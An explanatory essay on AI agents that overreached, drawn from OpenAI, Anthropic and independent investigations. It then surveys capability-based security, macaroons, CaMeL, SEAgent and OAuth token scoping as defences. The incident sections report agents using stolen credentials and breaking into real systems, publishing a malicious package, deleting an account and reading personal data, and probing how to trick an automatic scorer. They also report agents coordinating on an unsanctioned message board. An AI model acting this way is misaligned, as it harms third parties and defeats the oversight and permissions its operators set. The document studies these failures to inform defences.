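Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident from inside OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

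OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many agents were already confident that their task had no solution.

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They didn't submit these flags because they had read the paper describing the test and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. The agents could have got a perfect score by submitting those flags, so the attack was unnecessary even for cheating.

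The accounts also differ on the number of stolen credentials. OpenAI says the agent found 14 and confirmed that the accounts could write to Hugging Face, while Wijk and colleagues mention two that worked. The discrepancy makes little difference to the outcome, because the agent posted what it found on the message board, where it was available to hundreds of other agents.

That sharing complicates the idea of overreach as something an agent does without an attacker's instructions. No outsider directed these agents, but many received requests and assignments from one another, and Wijk and colleagues think they may have treated these as instructions. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

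The investigation was independent but narrow. The three researchers spent six days on site. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They couldn't query the main model. There was too much material to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they warn that its summaries may have been too charitable. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and didn't assess the security damage or the safeguards. Their work is therefore good evidence about how the agents behaved, but the figures for what was taken come from the companies.

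### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes models that broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. All four happened in security exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular, in which the models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag.

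According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope. As in OpenAI's test, the production safeguards were off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats the UK AI Security Institute's incident separately because the institute had opened internet access on purpose.

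Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in its exercise for a made-up company's staff to install a software package that didn't exist. It registered an account on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and published a malicious package under that name. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One was a security company's automatic scanner, which exposed the company's credentials to the model. Mythos 5, which had not known the company existed when it published the package, used them to enter the company's live database.

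An internal research model lost its target when the exercise shut the machine down after 24 hours. It scanned about 9,000 other addresses, broke into neighbouring systems with tokens and passwords it found there, and stopped when it recognised a real company. Anthropic initially presented the decision to stop as an encouraging sign. When Anthropic later replayed the run from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. With an added instruction that let it end a broken task without penalty, the model gave up every time, within four turns of discovering that the target was gone.

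The fourth incident involved the early version of Opus 4.6 that had tried repeatedly to stop. On a third party's machine, it found a password in a file and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed the machine's settings and read one person's personal information.

### When a system is reachable but not authorised

In one exercise, Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After a long attack on the intended target failed, it searched for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with nearly the same name. The model made the same mistake in four runs of the exercise. In those runs, it extracted the business's application and infrastructure credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' email addresses and chat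 histories and deleted an account.

Anthropic later paused the record of that run at various points and questioned the model. The model identified the business as a real operating company in 89% of its answers and described itself as authorised to access the system in 75%. It gave an arrangement between the organisers and a real company as the most likely explanation, on the grounds that the site had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network.

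A network's configuration determines which systems an agent can reach, but a system's owner decides whether the agent may use it. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. But it questioned the site's ownership or its own authority in only 1.5% of replays of the key moments.

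In Anthropic's replays, signs that the model lacked permission changed its behaviour much more than signs that the company was real. Proportionally, a notice forbidding access reduced the more harmful actions most. The model altered data, scanned the site or tried to get round its login in about 21% of unmodified replays, and in about 2% of those with the notice. These percentages are consistent with as few as 48 replays of each version, in which case the 2% would be a single run.

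Warnings about scope may lose their effect within a few turns. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading the reminder.

Anthropic has changed its mind about how much of the blame belongs to the models. In July, it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", largely because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. In its later assessment, it faults the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning that favoured carrying on. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues instead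 that the common partner makes this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach these systems, but not why they went on to use other people's passwords. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

### What collections of incidents can show

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, including Cyera, a data-security software company that has gathered 188 cases. Even one well-described case can show that a type of failure happens. In the PocketOS incident, for example, a token created for managing domains could delete a database. But we can't calculate a failure rate from the 188 cases, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble over the same period.

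A case also has to be noticed and published before anyone can collect it. Crane complained publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July hadn't detected the intrusions. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and even that review missed the January incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. The July review found incidents in six runs, or about 0.004%, but this isn't an overreach rate either, because Anthropic was looking for break-ins to outside systems and not for every borrowed token.

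Incident databases can keep early reports after better information appears. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, records "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) lists three affected organisations and dates the incidents from April to July, omitting the one in January. Both summaries are labelled as AI-generated, and the OECD says its monitor doesn't represent its official views.

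Many short reports also don't say what permissions the agent used, which is the most important detail for access control. Crane, for example, lists earlier complaints about Cursor, including a deleted dissertation and a deletion he puts at $57,000, but doesn't include this detail. Without it, a reader can't tell whether an agent misused access it had been given or found a credential on its own.

Nearly everyone who describes an incident has an interest in how it looks. Crane had lost his data and contacted lawyers. Abdelwahab used the reply to promote Railway's own tools for agents, and said their fixed set of operations makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models they investigated, and a security company benefits if the danger looks large. The most credible statements are those that hurt the party making them, such as Railway's admission that its API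 deleted volumes with no way to undo the deletion, or Anthropic's withdrawal of its more lenient verdict.

### The incidents compared

| Incident and task | Credential, issuer and purpose | What it allowed | Damage | In dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Replit**, July 2025: build an application | Database connection from Replit's platform, for building the application | Changing and deleting live data | Loss of the live database, later recovered | Little |
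| **Kiro**, December 2025: change a live Amazon system | An Amazon engineer's permissions, for running the service | Deleting the whole environment | 13-hour outage of one service | Whether to blame the agent or the permissions |
| **PocketOS**, April 2026: routine staging work | Railway token that PocketOS created to manage domains | Everything in the Railway account | Outage and emergency work; data later recovered | Whether Railway offered a suitable narrower token |
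| **OpenAI's package server**, May to July 2026: training and test tasks | Shared credential from OpenAI, for installing packages | Installing packages and leaving files for other agents | Unauthorised message board; server failure | Little |
| **Hugging Face**, July 2026: ExploitGym security test | Exposed credentials that Hugging Face had issued to users for their own accounts | Publishing from those accounts; wider access also required software flaws | Code run on 41 production servers; four private repositories copied | The agents' motive; the number of working credentials |
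| **Claude Mythos 5**, disclosed July 2026: security exercise | A security company's credentials, for its own scanner | Access to the company's live database | Malicious package on 15 systems; database entered | Whether the model really believed it was in a simulation |
| **Claude Opus 4.7**, disclosed July 2026: security exercise | None at first; it then extracted a real company's application and infrastructure credentials | Anthropic does not itemise their scope | Several hundred database rows exposed; one account deleted | How far the misconfigured test excuses the model |
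| **Anthropic's internal research model**, disclosed July 2026: security exercise | Tokens and passwords belonging to neighbouring systems' owners | Entry to those systems and their cloud accounts | Files downloaded; remote-control script installed | Whether its decision to stop was typical |
| **Early Claude Opus 4.6**, January 2026: security exercise | A third party's password, stored in a file | Administrator access to a machine | More credentials taken; settings changed; personal data read | Little so far; Anthropic has studied it less closely |

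## How does capability-based security work, and does it suit AI agents?

The PocketOS agent could use a Railway token because the account it ran under could read the file containing the token. Capability-based security removes this kind of access. A program starts with no permissions and can reach a resource only if a person or another program gives it a capability, an unforgeable reference that names the resource and grants defined rights over it. The idea dates from the 1960s, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI agents, though some use the word "capability" for something rather different.

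### Access lists and capabilities

Security researchers describe access as a table of subjects, such as people or running programs, and objects, such as files or databases. For the laptop with the failing test, the table ought to look like this:

| | Project repository | Colleague's private repository | Production database |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Read, write | None | Read, write, delete |
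| **Colleague** | Read, write | Read, write | Read |
| **Coding agent** | Read, push one branch | None | None |

An access-control list stores one column of the table with its object. The production database's list would show that the developer may read, change and delete it and that the colleague may read it. A capability system stores one row with its subject, so the agent would hold only a capability for the project repository.

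Both methods record the same table, but the table doesn't show how access changes or how finely a system distinguishes its subjects. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) therefore calls the equivalence of the two methods a myth. The names on an access-control list are hard to keep up to date when programs start and stop all the time, so in practice the lists name user accounts. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-control-list system that treated each running program as a separate subject. On an ordinary laptop, the agent therefore has no row of its own in the table and gets the developer's. An administrator can create a separate account for the agent, but that account will usually cover everything the agent ever does, not just the pull request it is working on.

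Shapiro (2004), in *Thinking About Capabilities*, credits the term to a 1966 paper by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, who were working out how several people's programs could safely share one computer. In their design, every computation had its own list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to an object and specified what the computation could do with it, such as read it or run it as a program. The computation referred to an object by its position in the list, so it could not refer to anything that wasn't on it.

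### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from a story about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler there, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file called STAT in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

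Tymshare also kept its billing records in SYSX, in a file called BILL. One user gave BILL as the name of the debugging file. The compiler had permission to write to SYSX, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission to write to SYSX, and it couldn't indicate which one it was using. Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse BILL by name, but then programmers would have to update it whenever somebody added another sensitive file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

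With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the user would supply a capability for the debugging output file instead of typing its name. The compiler would use the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A user who had no capability for BILL couldn't pass one to the compiler, so the mistake could not arise. Because a capability both identifies a file and grants the right to use it, the compiler can't combine one person's name for a file with another person's right to write to it.

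This solution depends on how the program uses what it holds. Miller and colleagues warn that a program which tries every key on its ring until one opens the door can still be a confused deputy. An agent that searches a disk for tokens and tries them is doing much the same thing. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) calls language-model agents confused deputies "by construction", because they act on text that may be ambiguous or hostile. At PocketOS, nobody tricked the agent, but it still used a token for a purpose the token's owner had never intended. If it had held capabilities only for the staging environment, it could not have referred to the production volume.

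### Handing access on and taking it back

If the coding agent starts a helper agent to run the tests, it can delegate access by passing the helper one of its capabilities. It can first attenuate that capability, for example by making it read-only. The helper can't receive more access from the agent than the agent has. This limit would have applied even to the helpers that Mythos 5.1 launched with their permission checks disabled.

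Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities can confine access to a chosen group of programs, despite critics' long-standing objection that a holder can pass a capability to anyone. They say that passing a capability requires a connection to the recipient, and that connection is itself a capability. If Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol, she must be able to reach both of them. A group of programs with no capability for anything outside the group therefore can't pass access out of it. The KeyKOS operating system achieved this kind of confinement in the 1980s.

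Another common objection is that no one can revoke a capability once a program holds it. This is literally true, but the owner can prepare for it by placing an intermediary between the holder and the resource:

1. Alice creates a forwarder that passes messages on to Carol, and keeps a separate control that can switch it off.
2. She gives Bob a capability for the forwarder, not for Carol.
3. Bob uses the forwarder as if it were Carol, and may pass it to others.
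4. Alice switches it off. Bob still has his capability, but it now leads nowhere, and so does every copy he passed on.

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, explain why earlier researchers had "proved" that capabilities couldn't do this. Their analysis considered only changes to which programs hold access to which resources, and overlooked what an intermediary program could do. Frantz (2015), in a mailing-list discussion of *Capability Myths Demolished*, quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the original model. The complaint has some force, because Alice must set up the forwarder before she grants access. This is fairly easy to arrange for an AI agent, since the harness already sits between the model and its tools.

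### Restrictions that a holder cannot remove

An online service can't put a protected reference in the memory of somebody else's computer, so it has to send text. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a text credential whose authority the holder can reduce without contacting the service that issued it. The holder does this by adding "caveats", which are conditions that a request must meet.

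The design relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly compute it without the key or work back from the code to the key. A macaroon builds a chain of these codes:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *caveat*ᵢ)

*K* is a key that only the service knows, and *id* is a public label that the service uses to look up the key. The macaroon contains the label, all the caveats and only the last code in the chain.

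Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a service that stores data in numbered chunks. With the codes shortened to their first and last characters, the chain is:

- *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*) = 90…fc, which gives access to every chunk
- *s*₁ = HMAC(90…fc, "chunk 100 to 500") = f5…30, which allows any operation on those chunks
- *s*₂ = HMAC(f5…30, "read only") = 0a…9f, which allows only reading from them

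An agent that receives the last of these macaroons can restrict a helper to one chunk by computing HMAC(0a…9f, "chunk 235") and passing on the result. It can't give itself permission to write, because that requires f5…30, which its macaroon doesn't contain. If it deletes "read only" and keeps the code 0a…9f, the service recomputes the chain from *K*, gets f5…30 instead and rejects the request. Adding a more generous caveat doesn't help, because a request must satisfy every caveat. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) proves that a holder can't remove or change caveats, provided that the underlying cryptography is sound.

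If Railway's tokens had worked this way, PocketOS could have added a caveat limiting its token to domain changes, even if Railway didn't offer a token with that limit. Railway's software would still have had to recognise the condition and check it on each request. PocketOS would also have had to keep the unrestricted token away from the agent, because an agent that finds *s*₀ can bypass the caveat without breaking the chain.

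### A token is only text

A macaroon is still a bearer token, so any program that can read it can copy and use it. The same is true of most credentials on a developer's laptop, which are strings of text, however narrow their scope. This is the main difficulty with applying capability-based security to agents on ordinary computers.

An agent that sends another agent its GitHub token gives it access to GitHub, but a true object capability can't be passed on as text. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes how seL4, a small operating-system kernel, keeps each program's capabilities in a table in memory that no program can reach. A program refers to a capability by its position in that program's table, such as 3. Sending that number to another agent doesn't share the capability, because position 3 in the recipient's table may hold something else or nothing.

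The same difference resolves an old dispute over confinement. In 1984, W. E. Boebert argued that capability systems couldn't stop secrets from leaking, because one program could write a capability into shared memory and another could read it out. Miller and colleagues answer that nearly all capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so permission to write data doesn't include permission to write capabilities. But they accept that Boebert is right about systems that don't distinguish the two. API keys and macaroons are data, so his objection applies to them. The agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion shared stolen credentials in much this way, through their message board.

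Caveats can make a copied macaroon less useful by making it expire within seconds or work only from one network address, though an address restriction wouldn't separate two agents on the same machine. A language model can only read and write text, so it can repeat any credential it receives directly. To give the model something closer to an object capability, the harness has to keep the credential and show the model a label that has no value anywhere else.

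### Does the holder have to be trusted?

Noyan (2026) argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that classical capability systems trust a program to hold its own credentials and limit the access they grant before passing them on, but that nobody should trust an AI agent to do this. Researchers working on Java made a similar argument in the 1990s, writing that any code with a capability "must be trusted to care for it properly". Miller and colleagues replied that the Java researchers had overlooked the possibility of restricting which programs the code can communicate with.

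Alhindi tested something close to this by building a team of five AI agents on seL4 to handle a small firm's invoices. Each agent and each tool runs in its own compartment. The agent that reads suppliers' emails has a capability for the inbox but none for the bank, so it can't pay anyone even if an email tells it to. One agent can approve payments and another can make them, but neither can do both. Whenever an agent calls a tool, the kernel gives the tool a number that identifies the agent, and the agent can't change that number. The firm's records therefore show which agent acted, whereas GitHub's log doesn't when an agent uses its developer's account.

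On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data agents read, these limits reduced successful attacks from 48% to 7% without significantly reducing task completion. When Alhindi also let the attacker control the agent's code, the kernel still blocked 73% of attacks. The second result is more relevant here because that test treats the agent as completely untrustworthy. seL4's security depends on its kernel of about 10,000 lines, not on the agent's good behaviour. Proof-checking software has verified that a program running on the kernel can change only what its capabilities cover. The proofs apply to particular configurations and assume that the hardware works correctly.

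Noyan's argument therefore holds for text tokens, which a holder can leak, but is too broad as a claim about capabilities. It also holds for how an agent uses its legitimate access. Alhindi acknowledges that the approval agent can approve a false invoice, which no capability check will detect. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which tests limits on delegation between agents, records 14 cases in which the attack used the same type of action as the user's real task, so a rule based on action type couldn't tell them apart. The limits also reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points, even with simulated human approval for some of the blocked actions.

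Communication is harder to limit than access to tools. On seL4, two agents can pass work to each other only if the designer has given them shared memory, so they would have no general message board. But an agent can still send a bad instruction over a permitted link. A shared tool that stores what one agent writes and shows it to another could probably carry messages too, as OpenAI's package server did.

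### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses capabilities for a different purpose, which is to prevent planted text from taking control of an agent. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two language models. A privileged model sees the user's request but no untrusted content, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts information from the untrusted content but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.

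Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a meeting time. The plan is to read the channel, extract the address and send the message. A hostile post in the channel can't add a step to this plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this property control-flow integrity and notes that untrusted data may still determine which of the plan's existing branches the interpreter follows. The post could also contain a false address for Bob.

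To deal with false data, the interpreter labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's, they don't give their holder access to anything. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that examines the labels and allows or denies the call.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows why such policies are hard to write. In its example, a homeowner asks an agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL made the correct plan, but the message contained a stranger's ID, so the stranger got access. A strict policy could refuse any ID that came from a message, but it would also refuse the daughter's.

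This conflict reduces the number of tasks that CaMeL can complete, although estimates of the reduction vary. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with "comparable task performance", and *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that it solves 77% of the benchmark's tasks. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that it solves only 7 of the 21 Slack tasks with its policies on. A similar system, TypeGuard, fell from 15 to 8 on the same tasks when its policies were enabled. Some tasks require an agent to read an untrusted file and act on what it contains, which these policies prevent unless someone vouches for the contents. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide for agents that mainly do such tasks.

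Coding could be even harder, because an agent has to see why a test failed before it can decide which file to change. Much of its plan therefore depends on content that the privileged model isn't allowed to read. Christodorescu and colleagues add that CaMeL needs tools with meaningful operations, such as "send email".

CaMeL also checks policies only when the plan reaches a tool call. The extension by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the whole plan before it starts. For a security team, one of their rules is:

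Always(*isolated*(*host*) ⇒ *approved*(*host*))

Under this rule, the agent must never cut a computer off from the network without approval. If any path through the plan breaks the rule, the checker returns that path to the privileged model so it can revise the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

### Mandatory rules for agents

Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that apply to every program and that programs can't change. SEAgent, built by Ji, Wu and colleagues, applies this approach to agents. It gives each tool five labels: what the tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether that output is private. As the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of the information passing between users, agents, tools and databases. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks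 the graph against a list of forbidden patterns.

One SEAgent rule blocks an agent from using a moderately or highly sensitive tool that writes or executes after the agent has read unverified material from outside. Under other rules, SEAgent can prompt the user to decide. If the user chooses to always allow a pattern, SEAgent adds a permanent exception.

Ji, Wu and colleagues report that none of the benchmark attacks succeeded and that SEAgent completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates tools from one another, completed up to 34% fewer. SEAgent's result is impressive, but the researchers wrote its policies for the types of attack in the benchmarks. An attack pattern they did not anticipate would get through, because SEAgent allows any action that matches no rule. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults is to deny any action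 that is not explicitly permitted.

SEAgent defines privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set needed to satisfy the user's request. This definition includes overreach because it doesn't require an attacker. But that set is usually unknown in advance, so Ji, Wu and colleagues narrow the problem by assuming that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to. The agent at Anthropic that used a colleague's GitHub token is a counterexample to that assumption.

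### When there is no attacker

The approaches differ most clearly in that situation. Suppose the developer's GitHub token has expired, and the agent goes looking for another.

| Approach | Effect on an agent that looks for a colleague's token | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Object capabilities, as in seL4 | It can't read the file, because it has no capability for it | Misuse the access it was given |
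| Macaroons | None; the colleague's token works as before | Use any stronger credential it can read |
| CaMeL | The failed push can't add a search for tokens to the running plan | Follow a bad plan that the privileged model wrote at the start, unless a policy blocks it |
| SEAgent | None, unless a rule forbids this sequence of tools | Anything that no rule forbids |

CaMeL's protection in this case is partly accidental. It comes from setting the plan before anything goes wrong, so a harness that replanned after every failure would lose much of it. SEAgent's administrators could write a rule against reading a credential file and then contacting an outside service, but they would have to anticipate that sequence.

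Object capabilities offer the strongest protection because the kernel's check doesn't depend on why the agent wants access. The check also gives the same result every time, which matters when an agent keeps trying. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with a monitor based on a language model, which might correctly refuse forbidden requests 99% of the time. If an agent made 100 forbidden requests and the monitor's errors were independent, the chance that at least one would get through would be about 63%.

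However, attack tests can't show how much overreach would fall. Alhindi's 7% and SEAgent's 0% come from tests with hostile instructions from outside, and an agent that misjudges its task may misuse different tools. Alhindi's agents also ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, old model. A more capable model might find more ways to misuse its access.

Iyer and Babu propose a measure that also works against an agent's own mistakes. Their system hides a risky tool until the task needs it and a trusted source has confirmed the authorisation. An agent summarising an email never sees the tool for deleting one, so neither a hostile message nor its own faulty plan can lead it to use that tool. The system doesn't prevent misuse of a tool once the agent has legitimately gained access to it.

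### Can people work with so little access?

*Capability Myths Demolished* covers revocation and confinement but not the complaint that strict limits are too inconvenient. Users may have to choose between a program that can't do its job and a stream of permission requests they soon stop reading. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro reply that the least authority needed for a job is, by definition, enough to do it, and that the system should provide it in the right amount and at the right time.

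In Hardy's compiler example, the user has to choose an output file anyway, and with capabilities that choice grants access to the file without an extra permission request. This works less well with an AI agent, because people often give it a goal without choosing any resources. "Fix the failing test" doesn't specify a file, a branch or a credential, so someone or something has to translate the request into capabilities.

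Alhindi avoids the problem by deciding before the system starts which tools each agent can use and which agents can work together. The designer can inspect the whole team's access in advance but can't change it while the system is running. That suits an accounts office with a settled routine. Fixing access in advance is much harder for a coding agent, whose next task may need a different repository. The user may also change the task halfway through, after the agent has read untrusted material. Christodorescu and colleagues note that erasing the agent's context and working out its permissions again would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

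## How can a credential be limited to one task?

Online services such as GitHub and Railway accept text tokens, not object capabilities. A token can still limit which actions its holder may take, on which resource, at which service, for how long, from which program and how many times. Most of these limits are defined in OAuth 2.0, a widely used authorization standard, and in its extensions, which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes as numbered documents called RFCs.

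In OAuth, a program called the client asks an authorization server for a token, which a service such as GitHub accepts. For an AI agent, the client should be the harness and not the model.

### Actions and resources

OAuth's original way to limit a token is a list of short labels called scopes, such as `channels:read`. Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig point out in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* that scopes usually describe the type of access but not where the holder will use it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and note that a scope like `files.read` doesn't specify which documents the agent may read, who may receive their contents, how many times the agent may use the permission, or that the permission ends with the task.

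Rich authorization requests (RFC 9396) replace the label with a structured description. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell's *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* gives the example of permission to transfer 45 euros to one merchant. Each description has a type, which the service defines, and can include the allowed actions and the identifier of a specific resource. A service can add its own fields, such as the name of a branch.

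A description covers every combination of the values it lists. If a client lists "read" and "write" along with "contacts" and "photos", it's asking for all four combinations. To read contacts and write photos but nothing else, it has to send two descriptions. The authorization server must reject any description with an unknown type or field, so a developer who misspells the branch field gets an error instead of a token for every branch.

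### The service that may accept the token

A service that receives a bearer token could present it to another service and act as the user there. Resource indicators (RFC 8707) address this by letting the client name the service where it intends to use the token. The authorization server writes that name into the token's audience field, and any other service should reject the token.

Campbell and colleagues encourage clients to name only one service per token, because the requested permissions apply at every service named. For example, a client that names a calendar and an address book and requests read and write access gets both permissions at each service.

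Audience limits are simple, but less common than one might expect. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) say in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* that many organisations have found them too cumbersome. They recommend tying the token to its holder as a more robust way to stop a service from reusing it.

### Lifetime, holder and number of uses

Lifetime is the easiest limit to set because the authorization server just writes an expiry time into the token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) includes an example token that lasts 60 seconds, for a single call from one internal service to another.

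DPoP (RFC 9449) limits the holder by tying the token to a pair of cryptographic keys. The client signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. It works as follows:

1. The client requests a token and signs a short proof with its private key.
2. The authorization server issues a token bound to a fingerprint of the matching public key.
3. For each request to a service, the client signs a new proof that contains the type of request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a short code computed from the token.
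4. The service checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint.

A program that copies a token tied to a private key can't use the token unless it can also use the key. If the colleague's GitHub token had been tied to a key on the colleague's own machine, the agent could have found the token but not used it.

The number of uses is harder to limit. A service can remember each proof's identifier and reject a repeat, but the holder can sign another proof. To limit the token itself to one use, the service has to record its first use. Jones and colleagues mention one-time use as a possible restriction but don't define a field for it.

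### Getting a narrow token from a broad one

Token exchange (RFC 8693) lets a harness trade a broad token for a narrower one. The harness sends the authorization server the developer's token and a second token that identifies the agent, and requests specific permissions on a specific service. If its policy allows the exchange, the server issues a new token that can name both the developer and the agent.

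Exchanging the developer's token for the agent's doesn't normally cancel the developer's token, so the harness has to keep that token where the agent can't read it. The two tokens also aren't linked after the exchange, so cancelling the developer's token doesn't necessarily cancel the agent's.

On Amazon's cloud, AWS, a program can temporarily assume a role, which is a named set of permissions, and attach a session policy that narrows it. The resulting credentials allow only what both the role and the session policy allow. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends this for agents, with sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. It also recommends a permission boundary, which caps what the role can do even if somebody later edits the role. Conditions can also restrict the credentials to certain regions or to the company's own network.

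GitHub's fine-grained personal access tokens can be limited to selected repositories, with separate permissions for code, pull requests and other features. A GitHub App, an integration with its own identity, can get tokens that have the same restrictions and expire after an hour. For the pull request, the agent needs write permission for code and for pull requests in one repository. Neither kind of token can be limited to a single branch, and write permission for code also allows merging, so the company needs a repository rule to protect the main branch.

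### The overlap of three grants

A token for an agent should allow only what three separate grants have in common:

effective access = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

*U* is what the user may do, *A* is the most the agent may do for any user, and *T* is what the current task requires. Silverlock proposes this rule and adds any restrictions set by the resource's owner.

Suppose the developer can push to the project repository, merge changes there and delete the production database. The agent's ceiling lets it push branches and open pull requests in any company repository but never merge. The task's grant covers reading the project repository, pushing one branch and opening one pull request. The permissions common to all three are the same as the task's grant, so the other two sets add no further limits in this example.

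The agent's ceiling and the developer's rights matter when the task's grant is wrong. If somebody includes permission to merge by mistake, the agent's ceiling removes it. If the grant includes the payroll repository, which the agent can reach but this developer can't, the developer's rights remove it. Without that second check, the developer could use the agent to read the payroll code, which is an example of the confused deputy problem.

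The rule assumes that the agent works for one user at a time. Silverlock describes an agent in a shared channel that can see revenue data on Alice's behalf but not on Bob's. The agent could use only data that both may see, which would make it less useful to Alice, or it could keep their work separate and lose the shared context. Silverlock doesn't know of any widely deployed system that fully solves this problem.

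### A token for the pull request

The invented token below combines these limits for the developer with the failing test. It is modelled on the payment token in Lodderstedt and colleagues' standard. GitHub's tokens have a different form.

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `company-auth` | Names the authorization server that issued the token |
| `sub` | `developer-17` | Names the person whose authority the agent is using |
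| `act.sub` | `coding-agent` | Names the program that is acting |
| `aud` | `code-host` | Names the only service that should accept the token |
| `iat` and `exp` | 10:00 and 11:00 | Give the times of issue and expiry |
| `jti` | `token-4821` | Identifies this token in the logs |
| `cnf.jkt` | Fingerprint of the harness's public key | Ties the token to the harness |
| `type` | `repository_change` | Names a kind of permission that the code host has defined |
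| `identifier` | `shop/website` | Names the repository |
| `actions` | `read`, `push`, `open_pull_request` | Lists what the agent may do there |
| `push_branch` | `fix-login-test` | Names the only branch the agent may push to |

The last four fields belong to the rich authorization request. If the code host checks every field, it and the other services will respond to the agent's requests like this:

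| Request | Result | Deciding field |
|---|---|---|
| Push a repair to `fix-login-test` at 10:20 | Accepted | All match |
| Open a pull request from that branch | Accepted | All match |
| Push directly to the main branch | Refused | `push_branch` |
| Merge the pull request | Refused | `actions` |
| Read the colleague's private repository | Refused | `identifier` |
| Delete the production database at the cloud provider | Refused | `aud` |
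| Push another change at 11:05 | Refused | `exp` |
| Push from a script that copied the token but can't use the key | Refused | `cnf.jkt` |

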